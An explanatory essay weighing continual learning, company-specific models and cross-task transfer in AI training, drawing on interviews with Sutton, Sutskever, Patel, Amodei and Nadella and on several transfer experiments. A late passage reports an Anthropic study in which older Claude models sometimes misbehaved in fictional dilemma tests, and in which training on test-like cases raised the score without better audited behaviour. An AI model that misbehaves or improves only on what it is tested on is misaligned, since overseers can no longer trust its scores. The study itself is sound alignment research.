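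Sutton argues in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the world must be far more complex than any one agent because it contains many others. An agent therefore has to approximate, and the most useful approximation depends on which part of the world it is in, so it has to learn again when it meets a new part. Faster computers don't obviously solve this, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), because they also let an agent sense the world in finer detail. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalises the idea that an agent too small for any fixed best solution should keep adapting.

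Sutton's favourite example is other people's minds, which matter to us and which nobody can turn into synthetic training data. That describes the finance director well. The hypothesis is hard to dispute for the world as a whole, but a contracts lawyer's job is a small part of the world, and a model might hold all of it. The hypothesis also shows only that something has to keep changing, which could be the notes read by a model with fixed weights. Javed replies that new context changes a model's state, but the weights need to change too. His example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to by watching their feet. Learning which clause a customer's lawyer will give up seems a much smaller change, and it might fit in a page of notes.

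Oak Lab is trying to build a system whose weights keep changing safely. The obvious danger is catastrophic forgetting, since training on one new example can damage what a model already knew. Sutton calls this "totally curable" and starts with how far each weight moves. Basic training uses one step size for every weight. He would give each weight its own, so that the update becomes

new weight = old weight − (that weight's step size) × (gradient for that weight)

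where the gradient measures how the error changes as the weight changes. The system would learn the step sizes too. Most would become tiny, so a new example would alter only the few weights it ought to alter.

The other part is an algorithm called continual backprop, which he and his colleagues published in *Nature*. A network starts with varied random weights, which help it learn, but ordinary training uses up this variety. Continual backprop keeps adding a few new units with random weights, and further training shows which ones are useful.

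The abstract of *The Oak Architecture*, a talk Sutton gave at the AI conference NeurIPS, describes a fuller design. The agent notices a feature of its surroundings, sets itself a subtask based on it, learns how to carry out the subtask, learns to predict the results of doing so, and uses the prediction to plan. In the contracts department, the feature might be that one customer's lawyer always strikes out the audit clause. The subtask would be to get the clause back, and the agent would learn that putting it into the second draft works but adds a round of negotiation. It could then allow for that round when promising a signing date.

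Oak Lab can't add all this to an existing language model, because its algorithms learn how to learn during training, so Javed would train a new model from scratch. Sutton also told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a language model is a poor starting point, since nothing in its training defines what makes an action good. This conflicts with Patel's newer plan, which deploys a language model after RL. Javed is less strict than Sutton, and told Sequoia that any amount of training before release is fine as long as the model keeps learning afterward.

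The company's target is a trillion-parameter model that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed says this is impossible today, because the memory alone would probably use more than that, but he thinks it could be done in five to ten years. Sutton calculates that if hardware efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so reaching 20 watts by then would require a model that runs on 2,000 watts now. Over five years, the gain would be only tenfold. Javed also expects the new methods to do worse than existing ones at first, and thinks the big laboratories are too tied to their products to accept that.

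### Copies that pool what they learn

A company with thousands of copies of one model could have each copy learn a different job and then merge the results. Patel described this to Sutskever as "explicitly your vision", a single model that comes to do every job in the economy. Sutskever neither rejected the idea nor expanded on it, and answered that broad deployment would probably bring rapid economic growth. In the December essay, Patel describes Millidge's version, in which specialised agents work and send what they learn back to a "hive mind" model, which trains on it in batches. People can't merge their experience like this, so if 10,000 lawyers each learn one thing this week, each gains only that one thing, plus whatever the others tell her.

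Tab, the autocomplete model in the programming tool Cursor, already learns after release in a simple way. It predicts which edit a programmer will accept, and its developers keep updating its weights from more than 400 million requests a day. This works because every user wants the same thing from it. Javed objects that he would want to teach his own copy something specific, without competing with 100,000 other people over what it learns.

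Pooling would therefore help most with professional skill, such as recognising a new kind of dangerous clause. Pooling firm-specific knowledge could do harm, because the supplier's lawyer may well be using the same model. A company would have good reason to keep the finance director's real limit out of the shared weights, so the model would need somewhere private to store it.

Patel expects diminishing returns as well. The first 1,000 agents working as consultants would each learn a great deal, the next 1,000 less, and the millionth might see nothing new. Sutskever has another reason to doubt that one model would take over everything. He expects competing companies to specialise, because once one has spent heavily on becoming superb at litigation, its rivals have little reason to repeat the effort. Patel objected that a single company could put a copy of its model into every job. Sutskever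 said the argument was valid but that his strong intuition was against it.

| Who | What goes out to work | Where the learning ends up | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | A fast learner with little knowledge, built by an undisclosed method | Rival companies' models, each with its own specialities | 5 to 20 years from late 2025 |
| Patel | A language model that RL has made competent | One shared model | An early form perhaps by the end of 2027, human level 5 to 10 years from late 2025 |
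| Sutton and Javed | A new model, trained from scratch to keep learning | Many separate minds of one design | Much better continual learning in a couple of years, the 20-watt model in 5 to 10 |

### What would count against the view

The clearest evidence against this view would be general models that took over whole jobs with fixed weights. A company would have to give a model the contracts lawyer's job for a year, with no more supervision than she gets, and find that it did as well as she had by the end of her own year. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes how this could happen if the platonic representation hypothesis is right. Training in rich enough simulations should then converge on the processes that generate reality, and an agent trained there would work in the real world without further learning.

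Sales of fixed models have already grown faster than Patel's argument would suggest. He wrote in December 2025 that knowledge workers earned tens of trillions of dollars a year, about 10,000 times the laboratories' revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion comes to about $67 billion a year. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, that is less than 500 times the revenue of this one company.

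Sutskever had said that companies following the present approach could make "stupendous revenue" even after it stalled, so sales alone wouldn't prove him wrong. Sutton calls large language models an amazing breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence, and says they will have had "a good run".

Patel openly defends raising his standard for general AI. He writes that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He concludes that work involves more than he had realised, and he counts AI as general only when it can completely automate 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He predicts that by 2030 laboratories will have made significant progress on continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars, and that he will then say something else is missing. This weakens his case, because he doesn't expect learning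 on the job to be the last missing ability. In his 2026 essay he calls it an open empirical question whether RL alone could produce a fully general agent that does all its learning within the context window.

No learner of the kind Sutskever describes has appeared in public. NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that it had invested in Safe Superintelligence and would help increase the company's computing power tenfold. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be near, but FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the rumours of a release in August and October proved false.

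Investors have backed several others with similar aims. Fortune (2026) lists Adaption Labs; Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek; and Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, a former student of Sutton. Another start-up, NeoCognition, raised $40 million for agents that specialise through experience, and its founder says current agents complete tasks as intended only half the time (The Next Web, *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience*). Founders like these have as much reason to stress the limits of fixed models as Amodei has to play them down. Sutskever's range of dates starts only in 2030.

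## The case for giving each field or company its own specialised model

A company that doesn't want to wait for Sutskever's learner can train an existing model further on its own work. People recommend this for two reasons, which they often treat as one. The first is performance, since a model trained mainly on contracts should review them better than a general model. The second is ownership, since a company whose working knowledge is absorbed by somebody else's model may lose its advantage over rivals who rent the same model. A company could get one benefit without the other, by owning a model that does worse than the one it used to rent, or by renting an excellent specialised model that all its competitors rent too.

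### Why a narrow model might do better

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, argue that specialised models should perform better. A developer has limited energy for training, and each task's share shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows, so a developer who chooses a few tasks should do better at those. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that a learning method works well only when its assumptions suit the problem. When one network learns several tasks, the tasks may also compete for its capacity or push the same weights in opposite directions, which researchers call negative transfer.

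They conclude that a system built to fold both proteins and laundry would probably do worse than a specialist at each task. Their main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its developers chose both the training data and the network design for this one task, and accuracy rose dramatically. But the example favours their case, because little of what a language model learns from the web would help it predict a protein's shape. Contracts lawyers, like most office workers, rely on ordinary language, arithmetic and a sense of how businesses work.

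They want specialised systems that pick up new tasks quickly, and they recommend that these systems first learn generic knowledge from large amounts of unlabelled data, much as pre-training does now. They also accept what Sutton calls the bitter lesson, that methods relying on more computing tend to beat methods relying on human knowledge of a field. They expect the builders of a protein model to need less and less knowledge of proteins, but they think the model will still benefit from working only on proteins. They agree with Amodei that training should start broad, but disagree with him about whether one set of weights should then do every job.

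### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied programs that look for the best of many options by trying them one at a time. Let f stand for a problem, meaning one particular assignment of costs to the options. For any two such programs A and B, and any number m of tries without repeats,

Σ P(results | f, m, A) = Σ P(results | f, m, B)

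where both sums run over every possible f, and P is the probability that the program meets a given list of costs in its m tries. So if every possible problem counts equally, the two programs do equally well on average, and whatever A gains on one class of problems it loses on the others.

Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning from labelled examples. Suppose a model has studied some clauses marked "safe" or "dangerous" and must now label three new ones. There are 2³ = 8 possible sets of right answers. Whichever label the model gives a clause, it is correct in four of the eight sets. Averaged over all eight, the guesses are therefore half right, whether they come from a coin toss, a general model or a specialist in contract law.

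The theorem can't show that narrow methods beat broad ones, because the specialist does no better than the coin. It shows that a method beats guessing only when its assumptions fit the problems it is used on. Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to make this point, and that use is sounder than their other one, which restates the theorem as their claim about finite energy. The theorem doesn't include an energy budget, so it doesn't support that claim. It also compares learning methods, not the models they produce, and a laboratory can use one method to train a general model and then a contracts model.

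The average also covers many problems that nobody has. Under most possible labellings of clauses, two clauses that differ by a comma are as likely to have opposite labels as the same one. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, shows that all methods perform equally over a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the answers among the questions always produces another problem in the set. Very few sets meet this condition, and Igel and Toussaint argue that the sets people care about probably don't. For example, shuffling the labels on a company's old clauses would produce a result that doesn't resemble any legal system.

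Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that the theorems are mainly valuable for analysing cases where some problems are more likely than others. Anyone who claims that a method works well in general should say which problems they expect. But he has also defended weighting all problems equally. According to *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), he replied to critics by averaging over all the possible ways of weighting problems, and again found that no method does better than another. This reply has the same problem as equal weighting, because it treats a world with no pattern as no less likely than a highly patterned one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind the theorems absurd for real situations, since our world is "massively structured".

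### Training that several tasks can share

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tried to measure that structure. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. At most about one random string in 500 million can be shortened by even 30 bits, but they found that real data can be shortened far more. They also showed that networks designed for images could learn from tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, with the columns rearranged as pixels. GPT-3, and even an untrained GPT model, gave higher probability to simpler number sequences. They argue that this shared bias towards simplicity explains why the transformer, a single kind of network, has replaced many specialised programs.

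If one general learning method works for every field, then fields don't need their own methods, but a company that wants its own weights can still train them with that general method.

The claim about budgets fails for a different reason if training in one field helps in another, and Goldfeder and colleagues concede that it can when tasks share structure. Suppose a developer spreads a budget B evenly over N fields, and each dollar spent on another field is worth s dollars of training on contracts. Contracts then receive the equivalent of

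B/N + s × (B − B/N)

If the $1 billion training run in Amodei's example is split evenly across 1,000 fields and nothing carries over between them, contracts get $1 million of training, which a specialist developer can easily beat. If one per cent of the training on other fields carries over, contracts get the equivalent of $11 million, and at ten per cent about $101 million. A little sharing therefore makes a general model expensive to match with a specialist trained from scratch. Where tasks interfere with each other, the share that carries over, s, is negative, and the specialist does better still. The value of s has to come from experiments, because no theorem can supply it.

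Few companies would start from scratch. They would take a general model that has already had $1 billion of training and train it further on contracts. The resulting model would gain practice with contracts and keep the general model's abilities, except any that the new training damages. This is the most convincing form of the performance argument, but it depends on somebody else doing the broad training first. The specialised model's lead would also be temporary if the next general model had a much larger training budget.

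Specialisation can also happen inside one general model. Goldfeder and colleagues point to networks that route each query to a particular part of their weights, and regard this as proof that specialisation wins. A buyer might draw the opposite conclusion, since one subscription to such a model provides many specialists. Microsoft AI (2026) trained three specialists while building its general model MAI-Thinking-1, one on science and mathematics, one on coding and tools, and one on helpfulness and safety.

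### Whether brains are general

The performance argument led to a public dispute in December 2025. LeCun had said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence, because people are specialised too. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough of the possible moves in memory. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" and argued that they and large AI models approximate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. On chess, he was more impressed that people had invented the game at all.

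Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people's limited time and memory let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They think we believe our intelligence is general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "general". Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around what it is learning, so the two sides differ mainly over how wide a range one system can cover. Office work is a tiny fraction of all computable tasks, so even if no model can do everything, one model could still handle contracts, accounts and software, which is all Amodei's plan requires.

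### Nadella's argument for owning what the model learns

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argued for company-owned models throughout the first half of 2026, and his case hardly depends on whether they perform better. At Davos in January, he said that a firm that can't put its tacit knowledge into the weights of a model it controls has no sovereignty and is "leaking enterprise value to some model company somewhere" (transcript in Digital Watch, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, 2026). He thought this mattered much more than the data centre's location.

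In a July essay on X, Nadella explained how companies would leak their own knowledge by using AI models. PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* (2026) quotes the essay at length. He began with the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 observation that buyers can't judge a piece of information without seeing it, by which point they already have it for free. Nadella wrote that with AI the buyer takes the risk, because a company has to give a model its own knowledge to make it useful. "You essentially pay for intelligence twice," he wrote, once in money and once in knowledge.

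He calls the knowledge that escapes "exhaust". It consists of the prompts people write, the tools their agents use and, most importantly, their corrections. Suppose the contracts lawyer changes a model's draft from two years' fees to one because no other supplier can do the work. That correction shows something the playbook leaves out. A few hundred more would give a fair picture of what the finance director accepts, which the company would have put in writing without meaning to.

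Nadella's remedy, in his June essay *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable* (2026), is for each firm to build its own "learning loop". Private tests show whether a model is improving at what matters to the business, and private RL environments let it practise on records of real work. His test of control is whether the firm could replace the general model without losing the "company veteran" expertise it has built up.

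| What the company would own | In the contracts department | If the company changes its general model |
|---|---|---|
| Private tests | Old drafts, with the changes a senior lawyer approved | Keeps them |
| Work records | Prompts, drafts and corrections | Keeps them |
| Private RL environment | A copy of the contracts system, with tasks and a grader | Keeps it, but must train the new model in it |
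| Searchable knowledge base | The playbook and notes on past deals | Keeps it |
| Adapted weights | A model trained on all of the above | Loses them, unless it goes on running the old model |

Nadella's January and June standards are therefore in tension. The weights that hold the company's tacit knowledge work only with the model they came from, so the company can't carry them over when it switches models. The rest of the loop is mostly written material, and a company could own all of that while renting a general model that reads it.

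A single company would also have to pay the whole $2.2 million for a set of 500 contract-review tasks by itself. About $1.2 million of that is for computing, which the company would have to pay for again with every new general model. Its own lawyers could write tasks for less than $2,000 each, and a small model would need less computing, but few contracts departments would spend even a tenth of the $2.2 million to teach a model the finance director's habits. A bank or an insurer with thousands of people doing similar work might spend that much.

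In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella admits that earlier attempts to build custom models by fine-tuning "kind of didn't work". He says companies had neither the tools nor a way to collect the data, but now have both. PPC Land notes that the July essay doesn't estimate how much value leaks or explain how a small firm without engineers would build any of this.

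### What the laboratories do with customers' data

The leak also depends on the model maker learning from what it sees, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on enterprise data. If so, the lawyer's correction never reaches the next model's weights. Anthropic's terms for the connector between Claude and the marketing software HubSpot allow some exceptions, such as when customers choose to give feedback or join a training programme.

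The dispute in 2026 was mostly about storage. In June Anthropic began keeping all chats with its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, for 30 days. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser to companies, who works closely with Anthropic, describing the companies' "almost allergic reaction". On 19 August OpenAI repeated that business customers could have zero data retention, and previewed Private Safety Processing, a feature that would add some storage but let customers hold the data themselves. Storing a chat for a month is different from training on it, but the customer still has to trust the laboratory for that month.

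Security experts told Forlini that a laboratory might learn from its customers in subtler ways than training on their data. For example, if it commissioned training tasks on a clause that its legal customers keep rewriting, its next model would handle that clause better for their competitors too. Since this would mostly spread professional skill, Nadella's warning applies most to firms that sell such skill, so a law firm has more to lose than a software company that employs a lawyer.

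A company that doesn't trust either laboratory can stop the leak without custom training by running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, on its own computers. But Forlini reports that this takes more technical expertise and may mean giving up the best performance in areas such as coding and financial analysis.

### Who sells custom training and who gains

Several companies now sell tools for doing what Nadella recommends. Microsoft released seven models of its own in June and wants each customer to train one in a private environment on its own records. Amazon's Nova Forge lets customers mix their own data into the training of its Nova models, and the French laboratory Mistral offers a similar service called Forge. Thinking Machines sells tools for fine-tuning open-weight models. In July it released its own open-weight model, Inkling, which Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech's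 top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, describes as good across many tasks but not the best on the benchmarks. Palantir sells a platform that it says lets companies use any model without exposing the knowledge that gives them their edge. Other companies, such as Cursor, train their own models.

Demand is harder to judge. Nolan reports that open models handle 29 per cent of the traffic on software company Vercel's AI gateway. Some of those users may want control over their data, but open models also often cost far less than closed ones, and Amazon's technology chief told her that customers were moving to them partly to save money. She adds that the US government's decision to block access to Anthropic's Fable 5 models had made companies wary of relying on one supplier.

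Microsoft gains whichever approach a customer chooses, because it has invested billions in both OpenAI and Anthropic and also sells the private environments and switching tools that Nadella advises companies to get. Nadella confirmed to Stratechery that the deep customisation he has in mind works only with Microsoft's own models, so a customer who customised a model this way would have to repeat the training to move elsewhere. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"* points out that Microsoft's models lag behind its competitors', and that in March 2025 Nadella was saying that models were becoming commodities. If they had, no model maker could have captured the value he now worries about. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* argues that Microsoft helped build the trap Nadella describes.

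Nadella also complains that laboratories train on public data but restrict distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. He wants every company to have the right to distil. Microsoft already has access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and he told Stratechery that the company distils OpenAI's models to improve its own.

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, says that business customers are privately "livid" with their AI suppliers, and he sells them an alternative. Thinking Machines needs companies to want models they can alter, while OpenAI and Anthropic benefit when everyone rents the same model. Customers who don't plan to train anything have also gained a little from the dispute, because OpenAI was advertising zero retention within about two months of Anthropic's new rule.

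## Does training on many tasks carry over to jobs that were never trained?

The value of training one general model depends partly on transfer, which is how much practice in one field improves work in another. Amodei expects more transfer as RL covers a wider range of work. Sutskever thinks today's models are bad at it. Patel thinks general models will need a great deal of it, because many jobs give a model no way to practise.

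### The student with 10,000 hours

Sutskever compared AI models to a student who wants to be the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours, solves every problem and memorises all the proof techniques. A second student practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel guessed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed, though he could describe what that student has only as "it". He said that models are an even more extreme version of the first student, because laboratories collect every contest problem they can find and then generate variations.

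The comparison would explain why models with excellent test scores still make mistakes that puzzle him. For example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises and brings back the first.

Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. He suggested that pre-training might also be 10,000 hours of practice, which the laboratory doesn't have to create because the web already contains it. Sutskever answered that the two main strengths of pre-training are that there is an enormous amount of data and that nobody has to think hard about which data to use. RL lacks the second strength because somebody has to choose every environment.

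The comparison of the two students describes narrow training better than it describes Amodei's plan, which is closer to teaching a third student who spends 100 hours on each of 100 subjects. That student would probably adapt to a new job better than the contest champion, though it's unclear whether he would have "it". Patel put a similar choice to Sutskever, in which a laboratory can either keep adding environments or look for a method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve at something else. Amodei is betting that training on enough environments will produce a model that can do this.

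### Work that a model can't replay

In a 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that RL works well only in fields with two properties. Somebody must be able to check the result, and the model must be able to attempt the same task thousands of times from the same starting point. He calls the second property "grindability", and it matters because models learn so little from each attempt. Coding has both properties, since a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a project.

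Patel's test case is computer use, in which a model operates websites and programs. The results are easy to check, for example by seeing whether the agent ordered the right item on Etsy. But a thousand agents can't all practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers have to build copies of such sites, which takes a lot of labour. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why computer use has improved more slowly than coding and mathematics.

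Court cases and elections are harder still. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun a trial without the closing speech to find out whether the speech won it. The contracts lawyer has the same problem on a smaller scale, because once she has offered a supplier two years' fees, she can't go back and open with one year's.

Patel also mentions that models see far less good visual material than text in pre-training, and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. An experiment by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, helps to separate this explanation from grindability. They built two versions of the same simulated environments, one showing the agent pictures and the other describing the same scene in text. The agent could replay both equally often. Models trained on one environment at a time averaged 70.4 with text and 48.4 with pictures.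 In the 200 failures they examined from a small vision model, the model had mostly misread the picture or misunderstood how its actions would change things.

Seeing is therefore a large part of the difficulty, even with unlimited practice. These simulations are much simpler than a real website, so they don't refute Patel, but they make computer use a poor example of his main point. Andrew Ng noted in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that a model pre-trained on the whole public web still struggled to use simple websites reliably. This lag may not last, though. Patel himself expects computer use to progress quickly once models can write faithful copies of common applications. Computer use would then come off his list, leaving the trial and the election.

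Grindability limits only what a model can practise directly. A model that transferred its skill from replayable tasks to other work wouldn't need to replay a trial, so Patel's argument depends on transfer being weak. In their February interview, Patel told Amodei that emphasising checkable tasks so heavily suggested doubt about transfer. Amodei said the opposite was true, and that Anthropic was already seeing "substantial generalization" from checkable tasks to others. He gave no figures, and his closest example was that models already write good comments in code.

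Patel later found a hint of doubt in Amodei's remark that a model may do worse when customers use it with a longer context than it had in training. Patel reasoned that if practice on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long ones, practice on office tasks is unlikely to prepare it to build a business. He admitted he might be reading too much into the remark, and he probably was, since handling longer text is a rather specific technical skill.

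### Training in one field and testing in another

Several groups have trained open models on one kind of task and tested them on others. Hu, Zhu and colleagues at the University of Illinois (*Breaking Barriers*, 2025) trained three copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each: one on mathematics, one on programming, and one on a mixture of knowledge subjects. They tested all three on 16 benchmarks, including some in law, medicine and finance. None improved significantly overall on the fields it hadn't practised. Training on mathematics did improve programming, but training on either lowered scores on the knowledge subjects.

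Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, got a more hopeful result when they trained a larger model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding each correct final answer, and trained others to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. The RL copy improved at programming, science and several other subjects, and its ability to follow instructions hardly changed. In the copy that imitated long worked solutions, the programming score fell from 29.7 to 21.9 per cent and the score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3.

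Office work is more like a series of actions than a set of exam questions, so *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained agents in one of five simulated environments and tested them in the other four. The environments were an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a household and a small grid world. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to a real job. It trained GLM 4.6 on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a fictional seller of computer parts, then tested it on Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks across 32 applications, such as grading coursework and managing servers.

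| Researchers | Model | Practised on | Gain on the same kind of task, in points | Gain on other kinds, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Mathematics | 3.1 | −1.8 |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Mathematics | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3, 14 billion | Mathematics | 27.4 on a standard test | 10.9 on programming, 2.6 on medical questions |
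| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | One environment of five | 50.7 on average | 3.3 on average |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | One environment of five | 41.5 on average | 3.4 on average |
| Mehta and colleagues | GLM 4.6, 357 billion | Customer support | 11.4 | 6.8 on Toolathlon |

The starting model probably explains much of the disagreement over whether training on mathematics carries over to other tasks. Huan and colleagues started from a base model, which had not yet learned to answer questions properly, so almost any RL might have taught it to do that. Its score on a planning test rose from 10.7 to 65.4 per cent after training on mathematics, which is hard to attribute to better mathematical skill alone. The 1.5-billion-parameter model used by Hu and colleagues had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, so it had less room for this kind of improvement.

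In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) report results that fit this explanation. They trained Qwen models on 3,000 examples from each of six fields in turn. Mathematics, programming and science improved after practice in other fields, but logic puzzles, tables and predicting a program's output improved much less unless the model practised them directly. They suggest that the first three fields are so common in pre-training text that RL of almost any kind brings out what the model already knows. They note that other researchers have raised mathematics scores even with random rewards, particularly in Qwen models. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that a model trained on puzzle games did badly at the games but improved by 21.8 per cent at algebra.

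Some of what looks like transfer is therefore a model learning to use what it learned in pre-training. This is still useful to an employer. For example, textbook contract law is widely available on the web, and RL on other work may well make a model better at applying it. But that training can't teach the model a company's own rules, because they were never in the pre-training text.

The agent experiments show more directly that both good and bad habits can carry over to a new job. After practising with the search engine, the 7-billion-parameter model improved in the online shop from 28.6 to 47.1 per cent. It had learned to search for the key details, where the untrained agent pasted the whole request into the shop's search box. After practising in the grid world, the same model fell to 10.3 per cent in the shop, because the grid world lists the permitted actions at every step and the agent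 had come to rely on the list.

In Xi and colleagues' experiments, an agent improved about a fifteenth to a twelfth as much in new environments as in those it was trained in. In Mehta and colleagues' experiment, the gain on Toolathlon was three-fifths of the gain on customer support. Their model was far larger, and its new tasks needed many of the same habits as customer support, such as applying date limits and doing steps in the right order. They report that stronger models can lack such habits. GPT-5.2, for example, searched for all the November orders of a product with a tool that returns at most ten results, got exactly ten, and assumed the list was complete. An agent that has learned to request the remaining results will also find more of a company's old contracts.

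This is the most encouraging result for Amodei, but Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells such environments. They also didn't compare their realistic office with a cruder one, so the realism may matter less than they suggest. By contrast, Hu and colleagues compared models of different sizes in the same families and found that the larger ones gained even more in their own field relative to others, so scale alone doesn't seem to guarantee transfer.

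### Adding more environments

Amodei expects transfer to come from breadth, so a single environment is a harsh test of his view. *Agent-World* (2026) raised the number of training environments in steps from zero to 1,978 and tested the resulting models on four sets of tool-use tasks. The average score rose from 18.4 to 38.5 per cent, with most of the improvement coming by 500 environments. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which a Llama model trained on 20,000 artificial problems of four kinds did better on mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems.

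Zhu and colleagues got a different result with environments that use pictures. They kept total computing fixed and drew on a pool of 200 environments. Performance didn't rise steadily as they trained on more kinds of environment, and at some sizes of the mixture it fell. Part of the reason may be that each kind gets less practice when there are more of them. The researchers also suspected conflict between environments. For two environments i and j, the researchers compared the weight changes that each one called for, g_i and g_j, using

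cos(g_i, g_j) = (g_i · g_j) / (|g_i| |g_j|)

The result is 1 if the two changes point the same way and −1 if they point in exactly opposite directions. A negative value means that practice in one environment tends to undo progress in the other. Strongly negative values were more common with pictures than with text. Training one model on a mixture of environments, instead of a separate model for each, lowered performance by 10.7 per cent with pictures and 1.3 per cent with text.

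They then chose 30 environments that covered all 72 abilities they had identified, with as little duplication and conflict as possible. Training on those 30 could produce a better model than training on all 200. A laboratory therefore can't measure the breadth of its training by counting the environments it has bought, because a third imitation of Slack may teach a model nothing new.

Cheng and colleagues also trained models on their full collection of 92,000 problems from all six fields. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 43.3 per cent on 17 tests, compared with 35.4 for the best rival trained on public data. The improvement was greatest on tasks the rivals had not been trained on. On logic puzzles about who lives in which house, Cheng's model scored 39.4, while no rival scored above 1.

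The suite also included two tests from outside the six fields, on which the broad model scored 3.8 and 1.2 points lower than a rival with narrower training. The 32-billion-parameter version roughly tied with its best rival on one of these tests and beat it by 5.5 points on the other. Broad training helped greatly with the kinds of task it included but had small, uneven effects on the others. This may not matter to a customer whose own kind of work is in the training mixture.

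### Training on cases that resemble the test

Training can also fail to carry over when it targets conduct instead of skill. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes older Claude models that sometimes misbehaved in a test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score there, but not its results on separate audits of its behaviour.

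Broader training worked better. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the original test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AIs behaving well.

This is only indirect evidence about contracts or accounts, because behaving well isn't the same as doing a job well. It supports Sutskever's point that training modelled on a test can improve the score and little else, and Amodei's that well-chosen training can carry over a long way. If the same is true of professional skill, a lawyer's explanations of why clauses are dangerous might be better training material than thousands more marked-up clauses. The experiment also needed an audit that didn't resemble the training, which a buyer who sees only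 a benchmark score doesn't have.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

New models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once, which looks like evidence for a single general ability. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

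Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* goes a step further with principal component analysis, a method that looks for the few underlying quantities that best account for a table of scores. In its simplest form, with one such quantity, it treats the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) ≈ average(b) + weight(b) × G(m)

where G(m) is the model's overall level and weight(b) is how strongly the benchmark depends on it. This one quantity accounted for about half of all the variation in scores, and every benchmark had a positive weight. Knowing a model's general level therefore helps a buyer to predict its score on another benchmark of the usual kinds.

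The correlation between benchmark scores doesn't show why they move together. In a class of schoolchildren, marks in mathematics and history may rise together because some pupils learn quickly, or because some parents pay for tutors in every subject. Epoch AI makes the same distinction for models. In its "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In its "contingent" world, developers work on each ability separately because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

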